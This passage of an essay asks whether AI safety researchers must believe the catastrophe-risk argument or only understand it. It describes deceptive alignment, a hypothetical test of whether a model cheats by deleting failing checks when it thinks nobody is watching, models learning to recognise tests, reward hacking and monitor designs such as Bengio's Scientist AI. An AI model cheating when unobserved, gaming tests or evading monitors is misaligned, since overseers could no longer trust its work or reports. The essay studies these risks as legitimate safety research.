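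But their understanding had a gap. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* described another route to disaster, deceptive alignment. If an AI system somehow acquires a long-term goal during training, it will usually achieve more of that goal if it still has it after release, so it has a reason to behave well in training and avoid being changed. The commenter thought only one of Barak and Edelman's six supporting claims was relevant to this. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman accept that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect this to be relatively easy to avoid. Sceptics who want to work from the risk argument need to understand more than the version they find easiest to reject.

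### A test designed by a sceptic

Mina works on problems like deceptive alignment. She wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching.

She gives the model 2,000 office tasks, such as fixing faulty code. Each offers a chance to cheat, perhaps by deleting the check that the code keeps failing. Half the tasks include signs that people will review the work, and the other half include signs that suggest nobody will. The two sets are otherwise alike. The model fails if it cheats more often when review seems unlikely.

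To design this test, Mina has to assume that:

- The model has some aim its developers would object to, even if it is only to get a high score without doing the work.
- The model can tell from its surroundings whether anyone is likely to be watching.
- It has something to lose if people catch it, for example because they would retrain it.
- It will take a small opportunity to cheat instead of waiting for a big one.
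- Mina can influence whether it thinks it is alone.

The step Mina doubts, about AI gaining power over humanity, isn't on the list. The test works equally well whether or not she is right.

Suppose the model passes, cheating in none of the 1,000 unwatched tasks. Mina can use a standard rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of trials, to say with 95% confidence that the model cheats in fewer than about 0.3% of tasks like these. A company that gave it a million such tasks a day still couldn't rule out almost 3,000 cases of cheating daily.

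Even this modest reassurance depends on the last assumption. The rate of cheating Mina sees will be the share of unwatched tasks in which the model thinks no one is watching, multiplied by how often it cheats when it thinks so. If a model cheats half the time when it thinks no one is watching, and Mina's tasks convince it of that 20% of the time, she will see it cheat about 100 times. If her tasks are so artificial that only one in a thousand convinces it, the expected number of instances of cheating falls to 0.5. She then has about a 60% chance of seeing none, so the same model would probably pass.

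A pass also doesn't show whether the model has good goals or would resist a much bigger temptation. She would have to run the test again on the next model, which might be better at spotting the test.

If the model failed, the result would be only slightly easier to interpret. The model might have a hidden plan, or it might have learned from human writing that people take more care when the boss is in the room. Either way, the developers would have a fault to fix. On LessWrong, another commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* predicted that most people will remain unmoved each time researchers find a failure like this, because they can always say that it happened in a toy setting. Mina could do the same, so she would be wise to write down before she starts which result would make her take the risk more seriously.

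Someone who knew only that models may behave differently when watched could easily ruin the test. She might put "nobody is monitoring this conversation" at the top of the unwatched tasks, which a model could reasonably take as a sign of a test. She might compare the cheating rates on watched and unwatched tasks and pass a model that cheats equally often on both. Worst of all, she might retrain the model on the tasks it failed, rerun them and announce that she had fixed the problem. The cheating might well have stopped, but she couldn't tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to recognise her test.

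A researcher who understood the argument would check her test before trusting it. She could ask a colleague to train a model to cheat only when a particular sign of supervision is missing, then see whether the test catches the cheating without her knowing the sign. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend research on planted faults like this, known as Trojans, as small-scale practice for detecting a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. If the test misses the planted fault, passing it is very weak evidence that a model behaves well when unsupervised. Catching the fault would be encouraging, but Hubinger's worry about signals that trainers can't produce would remain.

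The test also partly answers Kokotajlo. An image generator satisfies almost none of Mina's assumptions, so we learn little about deceptive agents from its failures. But a current AI agent that can observe its surroundings and pursue a high score satisfies several.

Joel, who believes the conclusion but can't say which premise his project addresses, could make all of these mistakes. Yudkowsky would probably reply that the dangerous mistakes are the ones nobody has listed yet. He may be right, but then Mina and Joel both need more insight, and I see no reason to think Joel's belief would supply it.

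### What happens when the work gets hard

The most serious objection is that people drop assumptions they don't believe. Suppose Mina, who understands the risk argument but doesn't believe it, spends a year getting ambiguous results while a friend offers her an easier project that would produce papers quickly. She could tell herself more easily than a believer could that the premise of her research was silly.

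The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson has made a related complaint, that endorsement in general is spineless. Someone may defend a theory at a conference, then admit over drinks that he is only 40% confident in it. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, replies that endorsement can be more durable than belief. When strong evidence turns against a theory, a believer has to give up the belief or hold on to it irrationally. An endorser may have other reasons for endorsing the theory, such as that it is easy to test or that few other people are working on it, and those reasons can still hold despite that evidence.

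This applies quite well to Mina. If several years of good tests found no deception, someone who joined the field only because she expected a catastrophe should become less worried, and might sensibly leave. Mina would still be curious, and there might still be too few people doing careful tests. But Fleisher describes what it would be rational to do. He doesn't show that people who endorse an idea without believing it actually stay longer.

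One of Fleisher's examples counts against his view. He cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when the consensus was against them, to show that courageous scientists may defend ideas the evidence doesn't yet favour. But Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to help prove the theory, which suggests that he believed it rather than keeping an open mind about it.

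Mina could also stay in her job and quietly weaken the test, much as Carol, in Wentworth's example, drifted towards easier work. Her employer can take precautions against that. Audit firms rely on fixed procedures and second reviewers to keep auditors looking for fraud, even in companies they believe to be honest. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people in the military and in computer security routinely prepare for powerful adversaries and worst cases. A safety team could write down the assumption that the model may be deceptive, and have someone else check that Mina's tests are still based on it.

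Procedures help less when somebody has to act on the results. Fleisher says endorsement should guide people only within research, and that they should follow their real beliefs when they bet, build things or advise on policy. Suppose Mina's test gives an unclear result a week before her company plans to release the model. Her working assumption doesn't settle whether she should recommend a delay. Carla, who thinks catastrophe is likely, would probably want one. Tunde, who puts the chance at one in a thousand but cares about how much is at stake, might want one too. Mina might be more willing to let the release go ahead, unless she thinks a model that cheats when unobserved is a bad product anyway.

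## The case that neither belief nor understanding is needed

A model that cheats when nobody is watching is a bad product, so an engineer who has never thought about AI catastrophe still has a reason to fix it. Ruth, a hypothetical researcher who has seen the headlines and builds speech recognition software, might discover that her system confidently mishears orders in noisy restaurants. She writes a program that detects unfamiliar sounds and makes the system ask the customer to repeat the order. Years later, someone monitoring a far more powerful AI might use the same method to detect situations its training didn't cover, and the method would work even if Ruth had never believed or understood the risk argument.

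People who take this view want to judge research by its technical content, regardless of why the researcher did it. In an online discussion of academic safety groups, one participant argued that some work done for other reasons is more relevant to catastrophic risk than work motivated by that risk. Motives are also hard to judge. After about two hours reading academics' papers and websites, another participant could easily summarise their research but struggled to tell why they were doing it.

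### Accidents with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to describe AI safety with little mention of catastrophe, although it came partly from people who were worried about one. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor system design. It describes five research problems, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

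| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier research, as of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Little |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess | Little |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't keep asking people what they have lost | Some |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet | A lot |
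| Distributional shift | Use office cleaning methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | A lot |

These problems are harder than they look. The designers could penalise the robot for any change to the office, but then it would also try to stop other people from changing things. They could compare its effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but suddenly stopping is a bad idea for a robot carrying a heavy box. They could penalise influence, using a standard measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but on that measure a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for one bit, the same as a light switch. An engineer could find all these flaws without having an opinion about human extinction.

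The paper makes a fairly narrow claim about catastrophe. After mentioning superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, Amodei and his co-authors write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They think such scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They don't say the scenarios are unlikely, and they expect their five problems to become more important as AI grows more capable.

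At least two of the co-authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, took the larger danger seriously. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) describes Amodei as concerned about AI risk, and reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems. He thought people could work on safety research like any other area of machine learning. Christiano says in *AI alignment*, a page on his website, that failing at alignment could make humanity's future much worse.

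Many researchers in 2016 didn't want to hear about long-term risks. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalls watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing speakers repeatedly insist that people should talk only about short-term issues. A researcher who agreed with those speakers could still work on how to keep a robot from knocking over a vase.

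But someone first had to identify the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." Researchers had already written a lot about safe exploration and distributional shift, since ordinary engineers run into both. They had written much less about side effects and reward hacking, which are closer to the danger the risk argument describes, that an AI's goals will differ from what its developers intended. This may mean that people who had thought about catastrophe noticed problems that others had missed. The paper suggests another explanation, that earlier systems were too simple for these problems to come up much. Either way, the paper is good evidence that people can work on such problems without the risk argument, but much weaker evidence that a field in which nobody understood the argument would have found them.

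People who start from deployed systems may notice other gaps in safety frameworks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original paper's five problems with real cases and looks for what existing frameworks don't adequately address. The original list sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it is little help when, for example, a hospital uses a well-designed system for the wrong job.

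### Christiano and Casper

By 2022, Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and wanted to keep its goals distinct from current uses of the same techniques. In his post "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications", he worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make extremely cautious and inoffensive systems, and that people who found these systems annoying might turn against alignment. He still favoured trying the techniques on existing systems, because this could help researchers avoid worse failures later.

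Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who studies the internal workings of AI models, published what he called "a reply but not an objection". He wanted people concerned about existential risk to put much more emphasis on present applications, for three reasons:

- **Present harms matter in themselves.** His examples include unemployment, biased systems, AI weapons and the misuse of image generators. Anyone who cares about health or poverty should care about these too.
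- **Lessons carry over.** Safe self-driving cars would require better ways to handle unfamiliar situations. Good recommender systems would have to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want. Controlling AI weapons would require new national and international laws.
- **Safety researchers would gain allies.** Casper had spoken to several sympathetic outsiders who felt that the existential risk community dismissed their work and so hesitated to get involved.

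The first reason does little to persuade someone whose priority is preventing catastrophe. A commenter pointed out that a charitable person would still have to weigh present problems against everything else they could work on. Casper largely agreed, and said that if the first reason were his only one, most such work would be very worthy but probably not a top priority.

His point about allies is stronger, but he overstated it when he wrote that being more popular has virtually no downside. Another commenter replied that many of the people who build AI see critics of its present harms as "annoying scolds", so safety researchers who move closer to those critics might lose influence inside the companies.

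The two men disagreed most about whether lessons carry over. Christiano worried that people would mistake the anomaly detection he was working on for the kind that prevents car crashes. He was concerned that an AI might answer questions by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what is true, and that nobody would notice if it could fool people permanently. He was also concerned that it might recognize that it was being tested and behave differently once it concluded it was free to. Neither is likely to be the main problem with a self-driving car, whose makers can check its answers against the road. A reviewer who cared about cars would reasonably ask why Christiano didn't just fix the failures that cause the most crashes. He thought trying to please such a reviewer would push his research in a very unhealthy direction.

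Casper answered that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning that some inputs make it do bad things. He struggled to think of a tool that would find insidious bugs but no others. Someone suggested a lie detector for AI, which wouldn't help with a dangerous car because the car doesn't secretly know how to drive well and choose not to. Casper replied that the method behind one such detector could also look for other things inside a model. They eventually traced their disagreement to the difference between improving the general method, which also helps with cars, and tuning it to detect lies, which mostly doesn't.

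Casper is right that many tools will be useful for both purposes. But Christiano's example shows a problem with judging research by its content alone. His anomaly detector could be a good way to deal with a deceptive AI and a ridiculous way to prevent car crashes, even though the mathematics is the same. Anyone judging the detector has to know what it is for, which here means understanding part of the risk argument.

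Other readers objected that some questions, such as how to detect deception, are hard to study unless someone imagines more capable systems and asks how they could go wrong. Casper accepted this and said he saw the two kinds of work as overlapping. The overlap has probably grown, because since the Hugging Face attack, anyone who tests AI agents for a living has had a practical reason to worry about models that try to game the test. But people who wait until they encounter a problem start working on it later than those who saw it coming, and Yudkowsky would add that by the time the worst problems appear, it may be too late to start.

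### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people agree on a decision but not on the deeper reasons for it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply this idea to AI policy. They recommend such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people with very different philosophies could support.

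They also think that divided experts lose influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems kept to shared, concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. A few historical cases can't prove that unity causes success, but the advice is sensible.

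Stix and Maas suggest several areas where people worried about near-term and long-term harms could cooperate, including military AI, disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others might misuse. Better testing is another good candidate. Suppose the government asks Carla, who thinks catastrophe is likely, and Anton, who works on medical imaging and thinks the argument fails, whether outsiders should test AI systems before release. Both can recommend it, Carla because a test might expose a deceptive model and Anton because hospitals shouldn't buy software that misses tumours in patients unlike those in its training data.

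The agreement should be specific. Stix and Maas warn that people may agree on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", and mistake it for a policy. A certification scheme with named tests is much more useful. But once Carla and Anton start naming tests, Anton may see no point in an expensive test for hidden goals. Stix and Maas call these agreements brittle because the parties haven't worked out where their agreement ends. They also worry that a quick deal on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.

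The agreement breaks down altogether if Carla and Anton have to choose between two projects. Say they have money for only one:

- The first would improve scanners and save 500 lives.
- The second would improve tests for deception and reduce the probability of catastrophe by one millionth of its current value.

For simplicity, suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The expected number of lives saved by the second project is then 8,000 times the probability of catastrophe. If Carla puts that probability at 60%, she gets 4,800 lives and funds the test. If Anton puts it at 0.1%, he gets eight lives and funds the scanners. The test becomes the better choice above about 6%. The median answers in the last two rounds of the AI Impacts survey fall on either side of that figure, so a panel that used the median answer would have funded a different project after each round.

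I invented these figures, and nobody can measure a reduction of one millionth. If the real effect were ten times smaller, anyone below about 62% would choose the scanners, including Carla. But the example shows that two people can agree completely about the quality of both projects and still fund different ones because their beliefs about catastrophe differ.

However, the funders' beliefs are the ones that matter here, and the people who build the test don't need to share them. In *AI alignment topics*, a description of research he hoped to fund, Christiano asks for projects that address existential risk "rather than causing short-term problems" and that advance alignment more than AI in general. He adds that he won't dismiss a project for being too traditional. These criteria concern what the research would achieve, and Mina could meet them despite her doubts.

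### What counts as AI safety research

Funders who support "AI safety" also have to decide what the term covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Studies of bias and privacy would then belong to the field as fully as studies of AI takeover. Work on new forms of political representation, for example, would still fall outside it, because it aims to do good with AI rather than to prevent harm.

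The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of the term would best explain what existing safety research has in common and do most to reduce harm. They don't claim that everyone already uses their definition. They reject the idea that the field is mainly about catastrophes from future systems, partly because most technical safety work consists of experiments on current models. The same methods also apply to harms of very different sizes. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text that contained both.

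They also call the narrower definition gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments on a current model, but only one adds a paragraph about why the results should hold for much more capable systems. If only research on future catastrophes counts as safety, only that paper qualifies, although the experiments are equally good. In practice, the people who write that paragraph will be those who already accept the catastrophic framing.

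This is a good objection to rewarding researchers for using the right words, but a less convincing reason to ignore what the paragraph says. A result's value in preventing catastrophe depends heavily on whether it will hold for stronger systems, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that this varies from case to case. If Ruth can't tell whether her result will hold, a funder or another researcher has to work it out.

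Their definition also depends on purpose, since it refers to what a project aims to do. Ruth's program counts as safety research if she wrote it to protect restaurant customers with nut allergies, but probably doesn't if she only wanted fewer complaints about wrong orders, even if the code is identical. Someone who wants to judge research purely by its content would need a definition that, unlike Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, leaves out aims.

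Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. They reply that work on catastrophic harms would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. Carla and Anton would disagree about that, so a shared definition would put them in the same field without settling what to fund. *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer* gives a real example. Researchers in alignment and in human-computer interaction share many goals, but they choose drastically different topics because they expect AI to progress at very different speeds.

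Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice mostly holds despite this difficulty. They want conferences to accept research on both kinds of harm, AI companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders to consider projects that never mention catastrophe. A funder could consider such projects while still believing that catastrophe matters most.

### Critics who would put present harms first

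Some critics go further and think talking about extinction is counterproductive. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, responds to a 2023 statement in which prominent AI figures called for making the reduction of extinction risk a global priority. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, which would give a superintelligence good reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only after someone had automated the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, and people would have many chances to intervene along the way.

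They also compare the concern to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. By this reasoning, a bad enough outcome outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. They point out that societies actually spend little on deflecting asteroids and more on problems such as clean energy. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on infinite stakes. It has less force against the many AI researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which is far higher than the chance of a major asteroid strike.

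Richards and his co-authors don't want existential risk research to stop. They support work on detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges in AI systems without any engineer intending it, and say this work can be justified without mentioning extinction. They are warier of making researchers fill in questionnaires about existential risk, which could distract them from asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 15 questions would presumably worry them, at least if a conference made answering them compulsory.

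Their main complaint is that attention is limited. They claim that prioritising existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that the reverse isn't true. They give little support for the second claim. If researchers and politicians can attend to only a few things, work on hiring algorithms also takes time away from work on deceptive agents, unless the same work helps with both.

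They rely on the chances to intervene, which they call "checkpoints", as signs that the danger is becoming more realistic. Examples include progress towards a fully automated economy and autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. They identified these by taking the argument for extinction seriously enough to ask what each route would require. Ruth can build an excellent detector without doing that, but she wouldn't know which checkpoints to watch.

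## How a researcher's reasons affect the choice of problem

Carla and Anton would fund different projects because they put different odds on catastrophe. A researcher who chooses her own projects is in much the same position, except that she allocates years of her working life instead of grant money.

### Two projects and one credence

The following example is invented. A researcher has three years to spend on one of two projects:

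- Project R, for robustness, would help AI systems cope with unfamiliar inputs. It is worth 10 points for the harms it would prevent now, plus 20 more if the risk argument is right.
- Project S would detect goals that an AI system is hiding. It is worth only 2 points now, but 100 more if the risk argument is right.

If her credence in the argument is *p*, then R is worth 10 + 20*p* and S is worth 2 + 100*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10%.

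| Credence in the risk argument | Project R | Project S | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | R |
| 2% | 10.4 | 4 | R |
| 10% | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 30% | 16 | 32 | S |

A researcher who puts the risk at 2% and picks R might understand the risk argument perfectly. She has made the right choice given what she believes, rather than avoiding a hard problem as Wentworth's Carol did.

The choice of project also depends on how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be, and people disagree about that. Suppose she cares about all the generations who would never be born, and so multiplies both catastrophe terms by 100. R is now worth 10 + 2,000*p* and S is worth 2 + 10,000*p*, so the probability at which they tie falls to 0.1%. With these values, Tunde, who puts the chance at one in a thousand, would rate the two projects equally. At 2%, S is worth 202 and R is worth 50. So we can't infer from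 her choice of project how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on a safety team at Google DeepMind, doubts that differences in values explain much about who does safety work. He discusses this with the economist Philip Trammell in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shah thinks it would be hard to tell safety researchers from people who make AI more capable just by how much they value safety and capability. He also thinks most safety researchers are probably not longtermists, people who make the far future a top moral priority. Trammell expects that he could guess better than chance, since someone who cares mainly about the next few decades has more reason to hurry, but he accepts that differences in belief may matter more. Neither has data. If Shah is right that most safety researchers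 are not longtermists, most of them are not using anything like the multiplier of 100, and their choice of problem has to depend more on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

People who don't count future generations also have to compare S with projects unrelated to AI. *antimonyanthony s shortform*, a collection of forum posts, objects to the idea that nobody needs to be persuaded to care about the far future. The author finds the danger to people alive today plausible, but has seen no convincing estimate that extra money for alignment would help them more than a top global health charity would. Some long-term problems, such as what values future societies will hold, may not affect anyone now alive, so someone with only near-term reasons would have little cause to work on them.

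Mina could get around her doubts by using somebody else's probability estimate. If she thinks the argument has a 2% chance of being right but her employer tells her to plan as though it were 30%, she will choose S, as a believer would. This strongly supports the view that understanding is enough.

She would have to keep using the borrowed number, even in hundreds of small decisions that nobody writes down. Neel Nanda describes why this might be hard in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, a similar page for Sam Clarke, who has written about AI governance. Nanda says his own view feels true to him, whereas deferring to other people feels like overriding his beliefs. He is describing his own experience, but anyone who has followed a company policy they thought was silly will recognise the feeling.

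An employer also can't supply the rest of the calculation as easily. A researcher has to work out what each project would do against a system with hidden goals to see that, if the argument is right, S is worth 100 points and R only 20. Joel believes the argument but couldn't do this. He might hear colleagues call robustness "safety work" and credit R with 120 points instead of 20. R would then score higher than S at every credence, and its lead would grow as Joel became more confident in the argument.

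### Alice persuades Bob

The credence in this example covers only the danger from AI systems with unintended goals. Suppose a researcher puts the total chance of catastrophe at 30%, but 20 points of that are for people using AI to wage war, which neither project would prevent. Only the other 10 points matter to her choice between R and S, and at 10% the two projects tie. A colleague whose 30 points are all for unintended goals should clearly choose S.

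In 2021, Clarke suggested that people introducing newcomers to the subject should start with a very general argument. Advanced AI may well arrive this century, and if it does, influencing it is probably one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. Shah replied with a short imaginary conversation. (His Alice and Bob are not the Alice and Bob in Wentworth's story.)

Alice, a safety researcher, tells Bob that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is fairly likely to arrive in the next century and will have a huge impact. Bob agrees that this sounds important. He thinks people should make sure that AGI doesn't discriminate against people of colour. He also thinks they should make sure that armies don't use it, because if one did, every country would have to follow and wars would become far more devastating. Alice is delighted. When Bob asks what he can do, she tells him that AGI mustn't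 pursue unintended goals, so he should work on learning from human feedback, and he does.

Shah thinks Alice has tricked Bob by persuading him to care about one problem and then giving him the solution to another. Bob should be doing something like campaigning against military AI, given the reasons that convinced him.

Bob's project may still be useful, but he should choose his problem based on his reasons for caring, because they determine what would count as success. If he makes AI follow instructions more reliably, armies may find it more attractive, which would make his main worry worse. He also can't judge when to stop. Learning from human feedback means having people rate an AI system's answers and training the system to earn higher ratings. Some safety researchers worked on this even though they thought that using it alone would probably lead to an AI takeover. They considered it better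 than training on goals a computer can score automatically, such as winning games, and they needed it to work fairly well before they could test more ambitious methods. A researcher with those reasons knows that better ratings are only a beginning, while Bob could reasonably think he had finished.

The field's name makes this kind of switch easy. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, said in 2020 that people worried about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. The euphemism made extinction easier to discuss, but it also led people to say odd things, such as that stopping self-driving cars from crashing isn't really AI safety. Alice and Bob could both say for years that they worked on safety without discovering that they meant different things.

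Clarke agreed that someone persuaded by one specific danger should work on that danger. He had meant that the general argument should come first, and that people should then think very carefully about what would go wrong and how to prevent it. He preferred this order because people who hear a single detailed scenario may reject the whole subject when they reject the scenario. Shah was happy with this. He had already compared the general argument to telling someone that the climate is in trouble, probably because of human activity. Hearing this might make them want to learn more, but they would need to know about greenhouse gases before they could do anything useful.

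This seems right, provided that people take the second step. Bob never gets the chance, because Alice gives him an answer. Even people who take it may not get far. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that few people have described the possible disasters in much detail, and those who have don't agree.

Research fields also don't match dangers one to one. Clarke helped run a survey that asked safety and governance researchers how likely various kinds of AI catastrophe were, including war, misuse and takeover by a superintelligence. When a reader tried to use the results to decide which fields deserved more attention, Clarke warned that the respondents were very uncertain and the scenarios overlapped. For example, better cooperation between countries could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. A researcher's reasons can therefore rule out many projects without identifying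 a single best one.

An AI professor in the Philippines told an interviewer that he didn't expect AGI this century, but wanted to make AI models easier to explain and to train them with less computing power. The interviewer thought the first project would help with safety and the second probably wouldn't. Both make sense for a professor who wants AI to be more practical, but someone worried about catastrophe would want to check whether more efficient training might also help developers build dangerous systems sooner.

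### Researchers who came because alignment was useful

David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, described a much larger group of such people in a 2026 history of how other AI researchers came to take the subject seriously. He had expected more of them to take up alignment out of curiosity, since it has the kind of fundamental, unsolved problems that scientists usually enjoy, but very few did. For years, students at AI conferences told him they wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time.

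Interest in alignment surged from 2020 because of large language models. GPT-3 could already do many of the things people now expect from chatbots, but getting it to do them took specialist skill. Alignment methods made such models much more useful, and within a few years most of the field accepted alignment as a core technical problem. Krueger says the usual attitude was that alignment was obviously a problem, but not an existential risk.

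This supports the view that belief is unnecessary, because a field that had dismissed the problem began to work on it without changing its mind about catastrophe. But Krueger was uneasy about which part of the problem the field took up. The popular methods trained one model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used its predictions to train another. He had worked on this approach himself, and thought it did little to show that anyone could trust the resulting system. He feared that AI would become aligned well enough to be very useful but not well enough to be safe.

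Researchers who wanted a useful model had much less reason to work on what was left, and companies selling the models had a strong reason to be content with it. In the invented example, these researchers chose R, which was the right choice for their purposes.

Krueger's account is one insider's memory of a large field, and he is hardly neutral because he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. He may also underrate curiosity, because other interested people may have stayed out of the field until they could see how to make progress, as Aaronson did.

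Krueger's account also suggests that researchers can come to believe the risk arguments through their work. He says that from 2021, and much more in 2022, experienced researchers who had watched language models improve began to ask him about human extinction. They hadn't needed the belief to enter the field. He doesn't say how many of them then changed their research, so readers can't judge whether the belief mattered.

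### Bengio changes his mind

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, knew about the arguments for AI risk for years without acting on them, largely because he thought human-level AI was a long way off. He changed his research after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, convinced him that human-level AI might be much closer. He has also spoken about his fear for his children and grandson.

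Before this, Bengio had mostly tried to make AI systems better at learning and reasoning. In 2021, he and his colleagues introduced GFlowNets, a method for training a neural network to propose many different promising candidates, such as molecules that might become drugs, instead of a single best one.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a very different goal, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without having aims of its own. It would produce competing theories of whatever it observed, weigh them to answer questions, and report how uncertain it was. Developers could use it to check another AI's plans. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm, and the developers' software would block the action if that chance was too high.

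Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop this idea. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. Someone who thought dangerous AI was a century away would have little reason to do this work.

His case is some of the best evidence that belief can matter in addition to understanding. He could easily have followed the argument before 2022, but he didn't redirect his work until he thought it might soon come true. However, he also read more about AI safety once he became worried, which may have improved his understanding of the argument. In the terms of the invented example, he probably raised both his credence and the weight he gave to the stakes, so nobody can tell which made the difference.

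But Bengio kept many of his earlier methods. The Scientist AI depends on drawing conclusions from many possible theories at once, and he and his co-authors suggest GFlowNets as one way to do this. His expertise still shaped his approach after his new beliefs had changed the problem he wanted to solve. An equally worried researcher with a different background might have chosen to study the inner workings of language models.

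He was also unusually free to change direction, because a famous professor in his late fifties can start a new line of research without worrying much about his next job. A doctoral student who reached the same conclusions would have risked far more by switching.

### What rewards leave for belief to do

Studies of how scientists choose problems suggest that the student's worry is reasonable. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) analysed millions of biomedical abstracts to see which chemicals researchers studied together. Most researchers stayed close to existing knowledge. Papers that made new connections were more likely to be highly cited, but the extra reward didn't make up for the risk of having nothing to publish. Prizewinners made riskier choices more often.

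*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025) examined millions of papers and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work tended to have. The same pattern held for scientists who turned to Covid-19 during the pandemic, even though the need for their help was obvious.

It takes a lot of money to change what people study. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers looked at how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that it took substantial funding to persuade a scientist to move even slightly away from her usual topics.

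Funding terms matter too. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared similarly accomplished life scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its researchers several years of support, freedom to change direction and some tolerance of early failure. Ordinary federal grants are shorter and more closely tied to a planned project. The Hughes researchers produced far more papers that were highly cited, and also more that flopped. Because the institute selects exceptional people, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of its terms from the effect of whom it selects.

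None of these studies measured whether scientists believed anything like the risk argument, and all but the one on changing fields are mainly about biology and medicine. AI researchers may be able to switch topics more easily because they can often reuse the same code and models. But career rewards probably matter in AI too, and the invented example can easily include them.

Suppose project R is also better for the researcher's career, by an amount she values as much as 8 points of benefit to the world. R is now worth 18 + 20*p* to her, and the credence at which the two projects tie rises from 10% to 20%. At a credence of 15%, she would have chosen S by 17 to 13, but now chooses R by 21 to 17. At 30%, she still chooses S. If the career advantage rises to 24 points, the projects tie at 40%, so she chooses R at 30% too. If the advantage exceeds 72 points, she chooses R even if she is certain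 that the risk argument is right.

Belief therefore has a real but limited role. It can change the choice of someone who is already nearly indifferent between problems, and it probably has the most influence on people with secure jobs, like Bengio, or students who haven't yet specialised. For many researchers between these extremes, a good grant may influence the choice as much as a good argument does. In the example, adding 8 points to the reward for S has the same effect as raising a researcher's credence by 10 percentage points.

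A funder who expects a catastrophe is more likely to offer that reward, but expecting one isn't enough if the funder also wants quick results. Alice, in Wentworth's story, might have stayed with her hard problem if somebody had offered her five years of funding and permission to fail.

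## What academic research shows

Tenured professors come closer to that freedom than most researchers, and universities now publish a great deal on AI safety. Much of it comes from people with no visible tie to the organisations that formed around the risk argument. If only believers could do useful safety research, most of these papers should do little to prevent catastrophe. Academia is therefore a good place to test the claim, though it is far easier to count papers than to tell what the researchers believe or how much each paper helps.

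### From nine papers to 999

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count posted on LessWrong in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: the safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

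Nine of these date from 2019 and 999 from 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 hadn't taken place yet. The conferences grew more than fourfold in that time, so the share is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

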